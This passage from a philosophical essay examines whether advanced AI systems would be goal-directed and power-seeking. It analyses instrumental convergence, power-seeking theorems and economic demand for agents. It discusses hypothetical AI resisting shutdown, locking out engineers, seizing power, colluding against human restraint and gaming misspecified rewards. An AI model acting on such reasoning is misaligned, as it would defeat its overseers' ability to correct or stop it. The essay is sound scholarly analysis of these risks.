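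Suppose a writer defines a goal-directed system as one that nobody can stop and that pursues its aims regardless of the harm to people. The conditional "if G then D" is then close to trivial, and can be defended without a theory of why AI systems would seek power. But G is now the claim that developers will build harmful, unstoppable machines, and anyone who doubts D will doubt G just as much. Evidence that AI systems can finish long tasks would not settle whether G is true. A definition can also include only part of the danger. If it includes resistance to correction, for example, the conditional is easier to defend, but the evidence for G has to show that AI systems will resist correction.

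When the definition of G includes the whole danger, the argument comes close to "P, therefore P". Sgaravatti thinks an argument of this form is circular whatever evidence a person has. Jackson, whom he quotes, prefers to call it "a waste of breath". On Jackson's account it need not beg the question, because someone who doubts P can still recognize evidence for P. By the same reasoning, a writer with direct evidence of harmful, unstoppable machines could convince a doubter, but the evidence alone would be enough, and dividing the argument into two premises would add nothing.

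The argument can also become circular through the reasons given for G, even if G has a clear and modest meaning. For example, an AI system might copy a file shortly before a scheduled shutdown. One observer calls this an attempt to survive, because she assumes that advanced AI systems have goals and that survival helps with most goals. She then cites the incident as evidence that advanced AI systems have goals. A doubter thinks the system was running a routine backup. The copied file alone can't settle their disagreement. They need more evidence, such as whether the system copies the file just as often when no shutdown is scheduled.

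Davies sets out Jackson's idea of support in terms of probability. Evidence E supports a hypothesis H, relative to background beliefs B, if

P(H | E and B) > P(H | B).

Suppose the doubter gives G a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If she thinks some piece of evidence is four times as likely when G is true as when it is false, her odds rise to 4 to 4, a probability of 50%. But if her beliefs about backups lead her to expect the copied file equally whether or not G is true, her probability stays at 20%.

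### A test for independence

The following test looks for both problems:

1. Fix the meaning of G first, in terms that people can apply without deciding whether D is true.
2. Ask whether someone who doubts D could accept the reasons for G while she still has that doubt.

Suppose an inspector wants a warehouse owner to move some white powder. He argues that the powder is explosive and that explosives are dangerous to store in the warehouse, so storing the powder there is dangerous. The owner doubts the conclusion.

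Suppose "explosive" means that a sample detonates in a laboratory test when a five-kilogram weight falls on it from half a metre. The owner can watch the test, accept the result and still think the warehouse is safe, perhaps because she keeps the powder wet. The inspector's argument passes the independence test, but he now needs separate evidence for his conditional premise, such as records of accidents in similar warehouses, and he may not find any.

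Now suppose "explosive" means "dangerous to store". The inspector no longer needs accident records to support the conditional, but the owner can't tell whether her powder is explosive in this sense without first settling whether it is dangerous to store, so the argument fails at step 1. If he shows her the laboratory result, she can fairly reply that it doesn't prove the powder is explosive in his sense.

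The argument can also fail at step 2. Suppose the inspector adopts the laboratory definition but never drops the weight. He records the powder as explosive because he believes everything from this supplier is explosive, and his only evidence for that is earlier reports he filled in the same way. His definition is fine, but the owner has no reason to accept his first premise.

A laboratory definition of agency might count an AI system as an agent if it keeps finding new ways to complete a task when testers block the old ones. Someone who expects AI to be harmless could run this test and accept a positive result. Anyone defending the conditional premise would then have to explain how persistence at a task leads to catastrophe.

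Following Beebee, the doubter in step 2 should be someone with ordinary doubts about D, such as one who expects AI systems to remain tools. No argument about AI has to satisfy someone who doubts that computers exist. If the doubter accepts the conditional, her doubts about D will also give her some reason to doubt G, but this alone does not make the argument circular. As Davies explains, new evidence for the premises may outweigh her original doubt. An argument that passes may still be bad, since the evidence for G could be weak or the conditional false.

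### Answering the charge or moving it

In the bank example, Smith could answer the charge of circularity by producing ten years of statements from another bank, which the manager can check without trusting him. Offering a second friend to vouch for the first would not help because, as Walton points out, such a chain could go on indefinitely without proving anything. Smith could also give the manager permission to ring a credit agency. This would not yet show that his credit is good, but it would give the manager a way to find out, and the agency's report might count against Smith.

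A defender of the AI argument has similar options. They can stop defining intelligence as the pursuit of goals, but if they then define goal-directedness so that it includes danger, they have moved the assumption from one premise to another. If they give reasons for G that pass the independence test, they have answered the charge of circularity. They can also fix the meaning of G and name observations that would count for or against it, which makes G an empirical question even before anyone has made the observations.

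The third option is progress, although it can look like an evasion because it leaves G unproved. A circular argument gives a doubter nothing to investigate. With this option, once both sides agree on what G means, they can examine the same products, training methods and test results without first agreeing about D, and either side may turn out to be wrong. Until they have those findings, a defender can assert the conditional but not D.

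If people change the meaning of G to suit the results, the progress is lost because they are settling the question by definition again. A defender might decide that any AI system that stops when told to was not really "advanced", and a critic might decide that no amount of persistence counts as having a goal.

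## The conditional premise: how goal-directed a system must be to be dangerous

After defining "goal-directed", a defender of the argument still has to show that goal-directed systems would be dangerous. The usual argument is instrumental convergence, which holds that power, money and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a capable system will pursue them at our expense. Writers on AI risk have often treated this step as the easy one. Several philosophers have recently examined it closely, and some think it falls well short of showing that catastrophe would follow.

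### A definition made to fit the argument

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith defines the systems that worry him by their abilities and two other properties, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make plans that serve its objectives, and then carries them out. His standard example is a person planning and then taking a trip from New York to San Francisco. A planner has strategic awareness if its models are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. It could predict about as well as a person could what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, and it would use that prediction in its plans.

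AlphaGo is a planner without strategic awareness, because it models only the Go board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not count as a planner unless it produces the plan to further some objective. Thermostats, forest fires and randomly twitching robots don't count as planners.

Carlsmith also lists what he does not assume. A planner need not:

- represent its objective explicitly, or maximize expected utility
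- plan all the time, or in a way that outsiders can easily detect
- have objectives that are simple, long-term or constant
- be a single unit, since many parts that don't plan can make up a system that does
- modify itself or go on learning
- have any particular opportunities to act, or make plans about the outside world
- have any aims left over once it has finished a task.

He explains that he chose the definitions to pick out the kind of thinking a system needs before arguments about the usefulness of power apply to its behaviour. A sceptic may suspect that fitting the definitions to the argument makes the conditional premise true by definition.

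Limiting the argument to strategically aware planners largely leaves open whether they will seek power. Similarly, a study of shark attacks might cover only people who swim in the sea, which makes an attack possible but does not settle how often attacks happen. A strategically aware planner could understand exactly what it would gain from more computing power, yet simply book the flight its user asked for and never seek power. Carlsmith therefore treats power-seeking as a separate premise with its own probability.

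Because the definition doesn't require a planner to have long-term aims, it is easier to show that AI systems will be planners but harder to defend the conditional claim that planners are dangerous. For example, a system whose only objective expires in ten minutes counts as a planner, but it would gain little from controlling a government.

Carlsmith considers dropping words like "agency" and "objective" and talking directly about systems that cause catastrophes. But readers would then want to know why anyone should expect such behaviour. He thinks instrumental convergence is the best answer, and that it works best for systems that plan in pursuit of objectives.

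Rohin Shah once suggested that by "goal-directed" he might mean being a "thing that pursues the standard convergent instrumental subgoals", a definition that would make part of the conditional trivial. He was commenting on the post that followed his one on coherence arguments, and his example was an assistant that pursues whatever its user is pursuing and drops an aim as soon as the user does. This assistant seemed to him less goal-directed than a system with a fixed aim, partly because it would not have all the usual instrumental subgoals.

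That definition requires a goal-directed system to gather resources and protect itself, so finishing long tasks would no longer be enough to show that an AI system is goal-directed. In the same sentence, Shah offered an alternative definition, a thing whose goal "is not defined in terms of someone else's goal". This definition concerns where the goal comes from and leaves open whether the system seeks power.

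### From useful to catastrophic

Nick Bostrom's standard statement of instrumental convergence begins with the claim that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims and adds a third:

- Goal Realization: some things would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
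- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. So Goal Realization can be true of money while Goal Pursuit fails for bank robbery. The gap between the second claim and the third is even wider. Most people want a salary, few would commit a serious crime for money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks most people would find world domination unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

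The conditional premise needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but most published statements of instrumental convergence give only Goal Realization. Even Goal Realization is open to dispute. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that instrumental convergence depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing accounts of promotion support the frightening version of the thesis.

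Defenders can reply that the bank example relies on human scruples, which AI systems may lack. Developers often reward a system for something slightly different from what they want. One simulated agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Systems can also learn a goal that works in training but goes wrong elsewhere. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys had also learned to pursue the keys themselves, so where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

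Thorstad accepts that such things happen but thinks they are far too mild to lead to catastrophe. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea has a misaligned goal but isn't dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else that disempowerment hardly counts. He doubts that a system clever enough to overpower humanity would misunderstand its instructions so badly. To illustrate this, he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

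*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), his earlier version of the paper, calls this the wise fool problem. The argument requires systems that are wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to see why they shouldn't.

The GPT-4o example is weak evidence, because knowing what people would condemn is different from caring about it. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, points out that hunters and soldiers work out what their targets are thinking to kill them. Thorstad (2024) himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and asks defenders to argue, not assume, that AI systems will lack the motivation. That is a fair request. Thinking about goals in general can't settle the conditional premise, because the answer depends partly on what training does to a system's motives.

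### A theorem about keeping options open

Other researchers have tried to do without claims about motives. In 2021 Alex Turner, Shah and three colleagues published *Optimal policies tend to seek power*, which contains the best-known mathematical results on the subject. Their idea is that an agent with more options can usually do better, whatever its goal.

Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or enter a workshop. Once inside, it chooses between painting and carving, and does that forever. Only the final activity matters to the robot, and it values the three endings at 3, 2 and 1 in some order. There are six possible orders:

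| Off | Painting | Carving | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Workshop |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Workshop |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Workshop |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Workshop |

The workshop is the better choice in four cases out of six. If it offered nine activities, shutting down would be best in only one case out of ten.

Turner and colleagues measure the power of a position *s* by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

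Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

V\*(*s*) is the total reward from following the best policy, and γ is the weight the agent gives to reward one step later relative to reward now. Subtracting R(*s*) excludes the reward for the present state. The factor at the front keeps the result finite for very patient agents. In the example, being off has a power of (3 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 2. The workshop lets the robot take the better of two endings, so the workshop's power is (3 + 3 + 2) / 3, or about 2.67.

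The general theorem compares the futures open to an agent from two positions. If, after relabelling some states, the futures available from the first position include all those available from the second, then the first gives the agent at least as much power on "most" reward functions. "Most" here means that at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first position as favour the second. A second theorem gives the same result for which move is best, provided no other move leads to the states in question. Being off allows only one future, so it tends not to be the best option. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them, "if physically possible". They also conjectured that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

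Thorstad has three objections. First, the theorems are about keeping options open, and avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. "Power" here means being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales will seek it too. A defender could answer that staying in operation requires resources and control over anyone with access to the off switch. That is plausible for some agents, but the theorems don't establish how much control they would want or how much they would harm us to get it.

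His second objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the robot's off state with ten connected states where it counts sheep and can never leave. The workshop has only two endings, so the theorem now implies that most agents would choose Dreamland. If the twelve endings are given different values in random order, the best one has a ten in twelve chance of being in Dreamland. One response is to accept that most agents would go and count sheep, which would give designers an easy way to make them harmless. The other is that a clever robot would notice that all ten states are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad finds this more sensible, but it undermines the original result, which also relied on counting states regardless of what they are like.

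The third objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would be a robber, but that doesn't mean he is lucky not to be one, because the values he got from his upbringing were not random. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to have turned out a criminal.

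This is the strongest objection to treating the theorem as a prediction. Developers choose rewards, tests and training data deliberately, and the model leaves those choices out. At most, the theorem shows that, in the words of the 2024 paper, "some judgment should be applied" in designing AI systems.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives defenders a more careful way to use such results. If agents tend by default to pursue power, it is hard to be very confident, before deploying a new system, that training has removed the tendency. The theorem describes what to expect when we know nothing about a system's goals, and two further premises (that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and that alignment is difficult) explain why we might know so little. Tarsney doesn't endorse all of this argument, and he is unsure whether alignment will be hard.

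### What agents with random goals would do

Turner and colleagues assumed that agents collect rewards step by step. Two philosophers have since asked what agents with random goals would do under more general assumptions, and reached different conclusions about power.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow imagines an agent called Sia whose desires we draw at random. If she has two acts to choose from, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With three or more acts, some biases appear. Suppose one act has a certain outcome, each of two others leads to one of four equally likely outcomes, and no two acts share an outcome. If Sia's desires for the outcomes are independent and follow the same normal distribution, she will choose the certain act about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30% of the time. The value of a gamble is an average of several random numbers,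 so it is rarely extreme. The value of the certain act is a single random number, so it is more often very high or very low, and when it is very high, Sia will usually choose that act.

Gallow finds three biases of this kind: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards preserving one's desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds none towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources or improving oneself. The biases are also limited, since in a decision among three acts with separate outcomes, even the act they most disfavour has at least a 25% chance of being chosen.

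One of the biases favors plans that involve seeking power, and another counts against them. Power brings more choices later, so there are more such plans for Sia to prefer, but these plans also leave more to chance. In a discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote that he had "no idea which of these biases will win out". He also doubts that disempowering people would keep an agent's options open, because it would leave fewer other agents to interact with. He concludes that instrumental rationality at best weakly supports the claim that superintelligence is likely to lead to catastrophe.

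Tarsney is more sympathetic. He treats a position as a set of available lotteries, meaning the different probabilities an agent could give to each outcome by choosing one strategy or another. An agent has more power when it has a wider range of lotteries to choose from, and "wider" can mean at least four things:

| Position A gives more power than B if | An agent with random goals is |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and more | more likely to choose A than B |
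| A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction | certain to choose A (probability 1) |
| A offers every lottery that B does, and more, once we relabel the outcomes | at least as likely to choose A as B |
| A extends B's range in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | more likely to choose A than B |

He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, that its goals are no more likely to favour one outcome than another, that no goals are ruled out in advance, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything.

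Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make it a tautology that power is useful, so the claim becomes easy to prove but uninteresting. Tarsney grants that his first two results are elementary, but they imply that an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get power of the kind in the second row. They also apply to survival, because an agent that no longer exists has only one lottery, and it could usually have had the same one by surviving and doing nothing.

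But most real choices involve trade-offs, and then there may be no fact about which position gives more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict what agents with random goals will choose. For example, with four possible outcomes, an agent in position A can rule out any one, leaving the others at a probability of 1/3 each. In position B, it can raise any one to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome (utility 0) and is happy with the rest (utility 1) gets an expected utility of 1 from A and 5/6 from B. An agent that wants one outcome (utility 1) and dislikes the rest (utility 0) gets 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on whether the agent is happy with most outcomes or only one.

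These limits matter much less if an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes with certainty. No expected utility maximizer could do better, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. So Tarsney thinks we can learn more from instrumental convergence about a system with a good chance of taking over than about one in a world of many competing powers, where pursuing power is risky and means giving up other things the agent might want.

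An agent can also seek power without taking it from others. If friends ordering pizza would each give in to any suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer, which is the situation people who expect misaligned AI have in mind.

Tarsney's results support Goal Realization and, for random goals, part of Goal Pursuit. He doesn't claim that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is true, or that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. But he points out that the argument for worrying doesn't need near-certainty, which critics tend to overlook. A 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough.

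### Systems that care about more than results

The agents in these models care only about where they end up. People also care about how they get there, and AI systems might too. Byrnes uses "consequentialist" for preferences about the state of the world after an action, especially long after it. He expects superintelligent systems to have some consequentialist preferences, because wanting a result is the best way to achieve ambitious things, but he thinks they could have other kinds as well.

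An AI with a goal about the distant future can act very differently from one whose goal also covers the time until then. If an AI wants Byrnes to have power in the distant future, its best plan might be to lock him up somewhere safe, take over everything and hand it to him later. If it wants him to keep his power the whole time, it can't use that plan, and would presumably accept his corrections along the way.

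Byrnes answers three arguments that systems will end up caring only about distant results:

- Systems that care only about results will beat the others. He replies that a system with mixed motives could still be strong enough to prevent any rival from appearing. John von Neumann cared about more than distant results, but a million very fast copies of him could do it.
- As a system reflects, its concern for results will crush its other preferences. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses all her intelligence to be one, and doesn't look for ways around it.
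- Training selects for whatever gets the most reward, and pure concern for reward gets the most. Byrnes takes this seriously for the usual kinds of reward, but thinks that other kinds, closer to the ones that produce compassion in people, could avoid it.

One commenter pressed the second point, arguing that a system that objects to committing murder itself may still build a successor without that objection, much as someone who can't bear to touch insects will happily pay another person to remove them. A system that wants people to stay alive, by contrast, will make sure its successor wants the same. So scruples about one's own conduct need something extra to survive from one generation of systems to the next. Byrnes replied that a person who builds a robot to murder a friend is a bad friend, so some scruples do cover what one's creations do. He was unsure whether this sense of responsibility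 would last.

A system with mixed motives can still be dangerous. The copies of von Neumann would be frightening despite their other preferences, and Byrnes himself expects future AI to be ruthless unless researchers find better ways of designing rewards. But his argument does change the conditional, because it implies that although power is useful to a system that cares somewhat about distant results, whether the system seeks power also depends on everything else it cares about.

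### When seeking power is worth it

Carlsmith (2025) comes to a similar view of his own earlier work in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, where he admits that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous". Showing that a system has some reason to seek power isn't enough, because it may have better reasons not to. He now divides the requirements into three parts.

The first concerns agency. The system must be able to plan, and it must consider a plan that involves seizing power. Its plans must also drive its behaviour in the case at hand, and it must stick to them long enough to carry them out. The second concerns motivation. The system must care at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and use it. For example, hacking into extra computers might help with a coding task, but not if the task is due in ten minutes.

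The third is that seeking power must be the better option overall. Carlsmith compares a system's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative, and gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about ten million dollars, but would have to flee the country and live under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, wants the money, minds lying and stealing, and fears failure.

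Suppose she rates her present life at 5, the money at 12, the lying and stealing at −3 and failure at −10. Theft is then worth 0.5 × (12 − 3) + 0.5 × (−10) = −0.5, so she keeps her job. Now suppose she is certain to succeed and can choose a method that doesn't trouble her conscience. Theft is then worth 12, so she takes the money, even though her motives haven't changed.

Carlsmith thinks that much of the classic literature focused on the second case, in which a superintelligence could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such a system need not worry about failure and can probably find a route that its scruples allow. Even a weak form of instrumental convergence is then enough, because the system need only prefer having the world to not having it. Without this assumption, a defender of the argument has to examine the system's options and motives in detail, which Carlsmith says the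 classic discussion tends to neglect.

This largely answers Thorstad's bank example, since few people have ever had a safe and painless way to acquire unlimited wealth. But a person who objects to the result itself, such as the loss to the bank's customers, still won't rob the bank when it becomes easy. An AI system that cared enough about people staying in charge would likewise turn down an easy takeover.

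Having many competing AI systems doesn't necessarily make us safe either. If we rely on some powerful systems to hold others in check, they could join forces, or each could stop taking orders. Carlsmith thinks we may well avoid a single system that can easily take over, but he expects it to be much harder to avoid a world in which people stay in charge only because AI systems don't try to seize power or because we succeed in restraining them.

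### Strong and weak goal-directedness

Taken together, these arguments show what kind of goal-directedness the conditional premise needs. It has five features:

- Concern for outcomes in the world. Power is useful to a system only if the system cares about something that power could bring about. AlphaGo's aims end at the edge of the board.
- A long horizon. There has to be time to gain power and then use it.
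- No built-in limit. Once a system has booked the flight it was asked to book, more power adds nothing. It might still gather resources beforehand to make the booking a little more certain, so the limit has to cover effort as well as results.
- Consistency. The system has to pursue the same outcomes from one day to the next, or its plans for gaining power will fall apart.
- Resistance to correction. If a system stops or changes its aims when people tell it to, they can deal with most mistakes before they become disasters.

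The last feature is the most disputed. A system with the other four seems to have a reason to resist being shut down or given a new goal, because either would leave its present goal unachieved. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject part of this reasoning. They argue that rationality alone doesn't require agents to protect their goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. Gallow, by contrast, found a bias towards preserving desires. Even if Southan and colleagues are right, a system might accept a new goal and still resist being switched off. Testers can check for resistance directly, without first deciding whether AI will be catastrophic.

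Strong goal-directedness combines all five: the system consistently pursues outcomes in the world, over long periods, without a built-in limit, and even against correction. Weak goal-directedness is planning and acting to finish a given task, within its limits and time span. Suppose a company tells an AI system to remove the bugs from a program by Friday. A weakly goal-directed system finds and fixes the bugs, reports back and stops, or stops on Wednesday if someone cancels the job. A strongly goal-directed one might try to keep the program free of bugs forever, and lock out the engineers on Saturday because they could introduce new ones.

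## First support for the agency premise: economic demand for agents

A company that wants the bugs out of a program by Friday can go about it in two ways. It can buy software that points out likely bugs and have an engineer fix them, or it can buy a system that finds the bugs, fixes them and tests the result. If the second way is cheaper, counting the engineer's time, the company has a reason to buy an agent. The economic argument for the agency premise, the claim that advanced AI systems will be goal-directed, generalizes from purchases like this one:

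1. People want outcomes, such as a working program or a paid invoice, more than they want advice on how to get them.
2. Most outcomes take a series of decisions, and the later ones depend on how the earlier ones turned out.
3. A system that plans and makes these decisions itself needs less human labour than one that only gives advice.
4. Buyers will therefore pay more for such a system, and developers will build it once they can.

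This argument doesn't depend on any particular definition of intelligence, but it can fail at steps 3 and 4. An agent saves no labour if checking its work takes longer than doing it, and buyers may avoid agents that do damage while working.

### What planning is good for

Carlsmith gives the fullest version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which asks whether developers will have strong incentives to build strategically aware planners once they can. He uses "incentive" broadly. If people will pay a lot for tables, and the cheapest way to make a table is out of flammable wood, then in his sense there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay more for tables that don't burn.

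In this sense, developers could have an incentive to build planners because customers want planning, because training a planner is the cheapest way to get something else customers want, or because planning tends to develop in sophisticated systems whether anyone wants it or not. Carlsmith puts most weight on the usefulness of planning. He would find it "a substantial source of comfort" if planners turned out not to be uniquely useful for some of the tasks we want done.

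He thinks planning is most valuable in complex, unfamiliar situations with little room for trial and error. A company can't launch the same product a thousand times to see which launch works best, so someone has to predict the result of each option and choose between them. The same is true of scientific experiments and military campaigns. Strategic awareness is useful for similar reasons. Anyone who wants an AI system to pursue a business or political objective will want it to understand who has power over the result. Even a system that only answers questions may do better if it plans which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

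Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubt. Translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to need a planner. Specialized systems may need less planning than general ones, much as a factory worker with one job needs less than a manager. He also thinks people have a poor record of predicting that AI will need some ability because humans use it. The self-driving cars of 2021 had little broad understanding of what was going on around them, though one might have expected them to need it. It was also unclear whether AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, did much high-level planning.

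These doubts weaken the inference from "people plan to do this task" to "an AI system must plan to do it", but they matter less when the customer is paying for the planning itself. For example, a chief executive who wants someone else to run a sales campaign needs them to plan it, not just supply facts about sales. Carlsmith suspects that the work we want AI to do has many "strategically-aware agentic planning shaped holes", and that leaving them unfilled would make AI safer but much less useful.

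### The person in the middle

The charity researcher Holden Karnofsky proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. He called this kind of program a tool: it calculates which action would do best by some measure and displays the answer, while an agent also carries out the action. Since programmers can usually separate the calculation from what happens next, Karnofsky thought they could build very capable tools and leave the acting to people.

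But the same separation makes a tool easy to convert into an agent, because a programmer only has to replace "display" with "execute". One participant in the debate recalled that within a few weeks of OpenAI offering access to a language model in June 2020, someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself.

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people will usually want to make the conversion. His economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time and the software becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

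1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*).

Suppose an insurance claim takes an hour, half of it software and half of it a human reviewer. If the software becomes 100 times faster, the claim still takes just over 30 minutes, and even instant software could only halve the original time. Removing the reviewer would have made the original process twice as fast, but it makes the improved one about 100 times faster, cutting the time from 30 minutes to 18 seconds. As the software improves, a company therefore gives up a larger speedup by keeping a person in the process.

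Speed is only part of the reason, because people can also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", where a person and a program play together. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters relied mostly on the program and won by choosing well among its suggestions. From about 2007, players increasingly won because their opponents made human errors, including clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves before the game.

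Chess is a favourable case for agents because every game has a clear result within hours. An insurer may learn only years later, in court, that it wrongly rejected a claim, so it has less evidence that its reviewer is making things worse. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, but thinks "the pressure will always be there".

He also argues that agents will be better at thinking than tools. A system can learn more efficiently if it chooses which data to study, how long to compute and when to consult an outside source. An agent that takes no actions is a tool, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it can learn when not to act.

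This is a weaker reason to expect goal-directed systems, because Gwern's examples of useful choices include attention mechanisms, which let a neural network concentrate on some parts of its input. A translation program that concentrates on the verb is choosing in this sense, but it need not steer towards outcomes in the world. One critic of the essay grants that people will build useful agents, but expects most of the intelligence to come from large models that only learn to predict fixed data. The economic argument would still hold if the critic were right, because customers would still be buying agents.

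### Goals that people supply

Rohin Shah's objection to coherence arguments left open whether people would choose to build goal-directed systems, but he gave two economic reasons to think they would. The first is that humans have goals and want powerful AI systems to help achieve them, so it seems natural to build systems that pursue goals too. The second is that a system pursuing a goal can find methods nobody had thought of. Shah's example is AlphaGo's 37th move in one of its Go games against the champion Lee Sedol. Goal-directed behaviour is one of the few known ways to get AI systems to exceed human performance, so customers who want better results than people can achieve have a reason to want it.

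However, Shah pointed out that the first reason applies to the person and the system taken together. Someone who wants to open a restaurant needs their combined work to be directed at that goal. The person could decide each morning what the system should do, and the system could plan only for that day. Together, they would still be working towards opening the restaurant over the course of a year.

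Such an arrangement could be extremely powerful. Shah did not think it would be safe, since he expected very powerful optimization to be dangerous even over a single day. He also saw that people might abandon it, because a user with a much more intelligent system would probably do best to delegate most or all decisions to it. The system would then look mostly goal-directed.

Gwern's calculation applies only partly here. A person who spends ten minutes each morning setting the day's work barely slows the system down. The delay is large only if she has to approve every step. Competition therefore puts much more pressure on people to stop supervising small decisions than to stop choosing the goals.

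### Services with limits

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Drexler (2019) turned this difference into a general case against building open-ended agents. He argued that we value AI systems for the services they provide, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that customers care about a service's scope, quality, reliability and cost. No single service needs every ability, and when people want a new service, developers can build it, increasingly with the help of AI systems that specialize in developing others. Drexler therefore rejected the assumption, shared by many writers, that the search for more useful AI would end in a single agent that improves itself and can do almost anything. He concluded that a self-modifying general agent offers "no compelling, practical motivation" for the extra difficulty and risk.

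Drexler thinks competition pushes services that perform bounded tasks away from open-ended goals, though one might expect the opposite. An efficient system, he argues, spends no computing power on modelling or searching for things outside its task, so its components would have no spare capacity to plan world domination.

Drexler responds to the argument from speed that the decisions that must be made fast are usually not the important ones. Missile defence and high-frequency trading reward split-second reactions, so he expects AI systems to take control of them. Strategy can be developed more slowly, even when it has to be carried out fast. American planners revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it allows for an overwhelming response within minutes. An AI system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also offer its users several excellent options, and a leader in a hurry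 can pick one on instinct. He therefore expects senior people to keep making the final decisions unless someone forces them out.

Drexler's reply works well against the view that the market will demand agents with open-ended aims, but not against the broader claim that it will demand agents, and he doesn't intend it to. His services include agents with stable and limited tasks. He also admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that general agents will probably be built unless someone actively prevents it, because so many people dream of building them. A user might also ask for a system that makes as much money as possible, which Drexler considers a particularly difficult problem. Four years later, he still thought his model fitted reality quite well, though language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated.

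Dividing a job among services doesn't necessarily remove the agent either. Carlsmith imagines a company that wants to automate the long-term planning of its chief executive:

- One system predicts how a plan would affect earnings.
- Another generates plans that the first expects to do well.
- A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical.
- A fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks and assigns them to further systems.

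The combination of systems is trying to raise the company's earnings, although no single system is. The combination makes plans, picks the ones that lead to the desired result and carries them out, so it meets Carlsmith's definition of a planner. Even if a step towards modular design makes the agency premise false of every part, the premise may therefore still be true of the whole system.

Modularity does let people intervene. The company could replace the third system with a panel of human judges who can veto plans. This is a safeguard if the judges read the plans and sometimes reject them, but if they approve 400 a day without reading them, the result is much the same as if a machine had approved them. Carlsmith expects pressure for efficiency to push companies towards full automation as AI systems become faster and more sophisticated.

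### Why buyers might pay for less agency

Katja Grace argues in the AI Impacts list of counterarguments that if strongly goal-directed systems are as dangerous as the conditional premise implies, customers have a reason not to want them. People buy goal-directed systems so that they can specify an objective without working out how to achieve it. A system can save them that work without pursuing the objective at every opportunity. Grace imagines one built from a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules, which reliably tidies a house but never searches for strange new ways to make it tidier. She expects customers to choose the level of goal-directedness that is worth its side effects, which may be well short of the maximum.

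Imagine three versions of a purchasing system, with yearly amounts in thousands of dollars:

| Version | Saves the buyer | Costs the buyer | Costs others | Net for the buyer | Net for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every order | 100 | 5 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Completes each order and stops | 160 | 20 | 60 | 140 | 80 |
| Cuts costs by any means, indefinitely | 200 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 10 |

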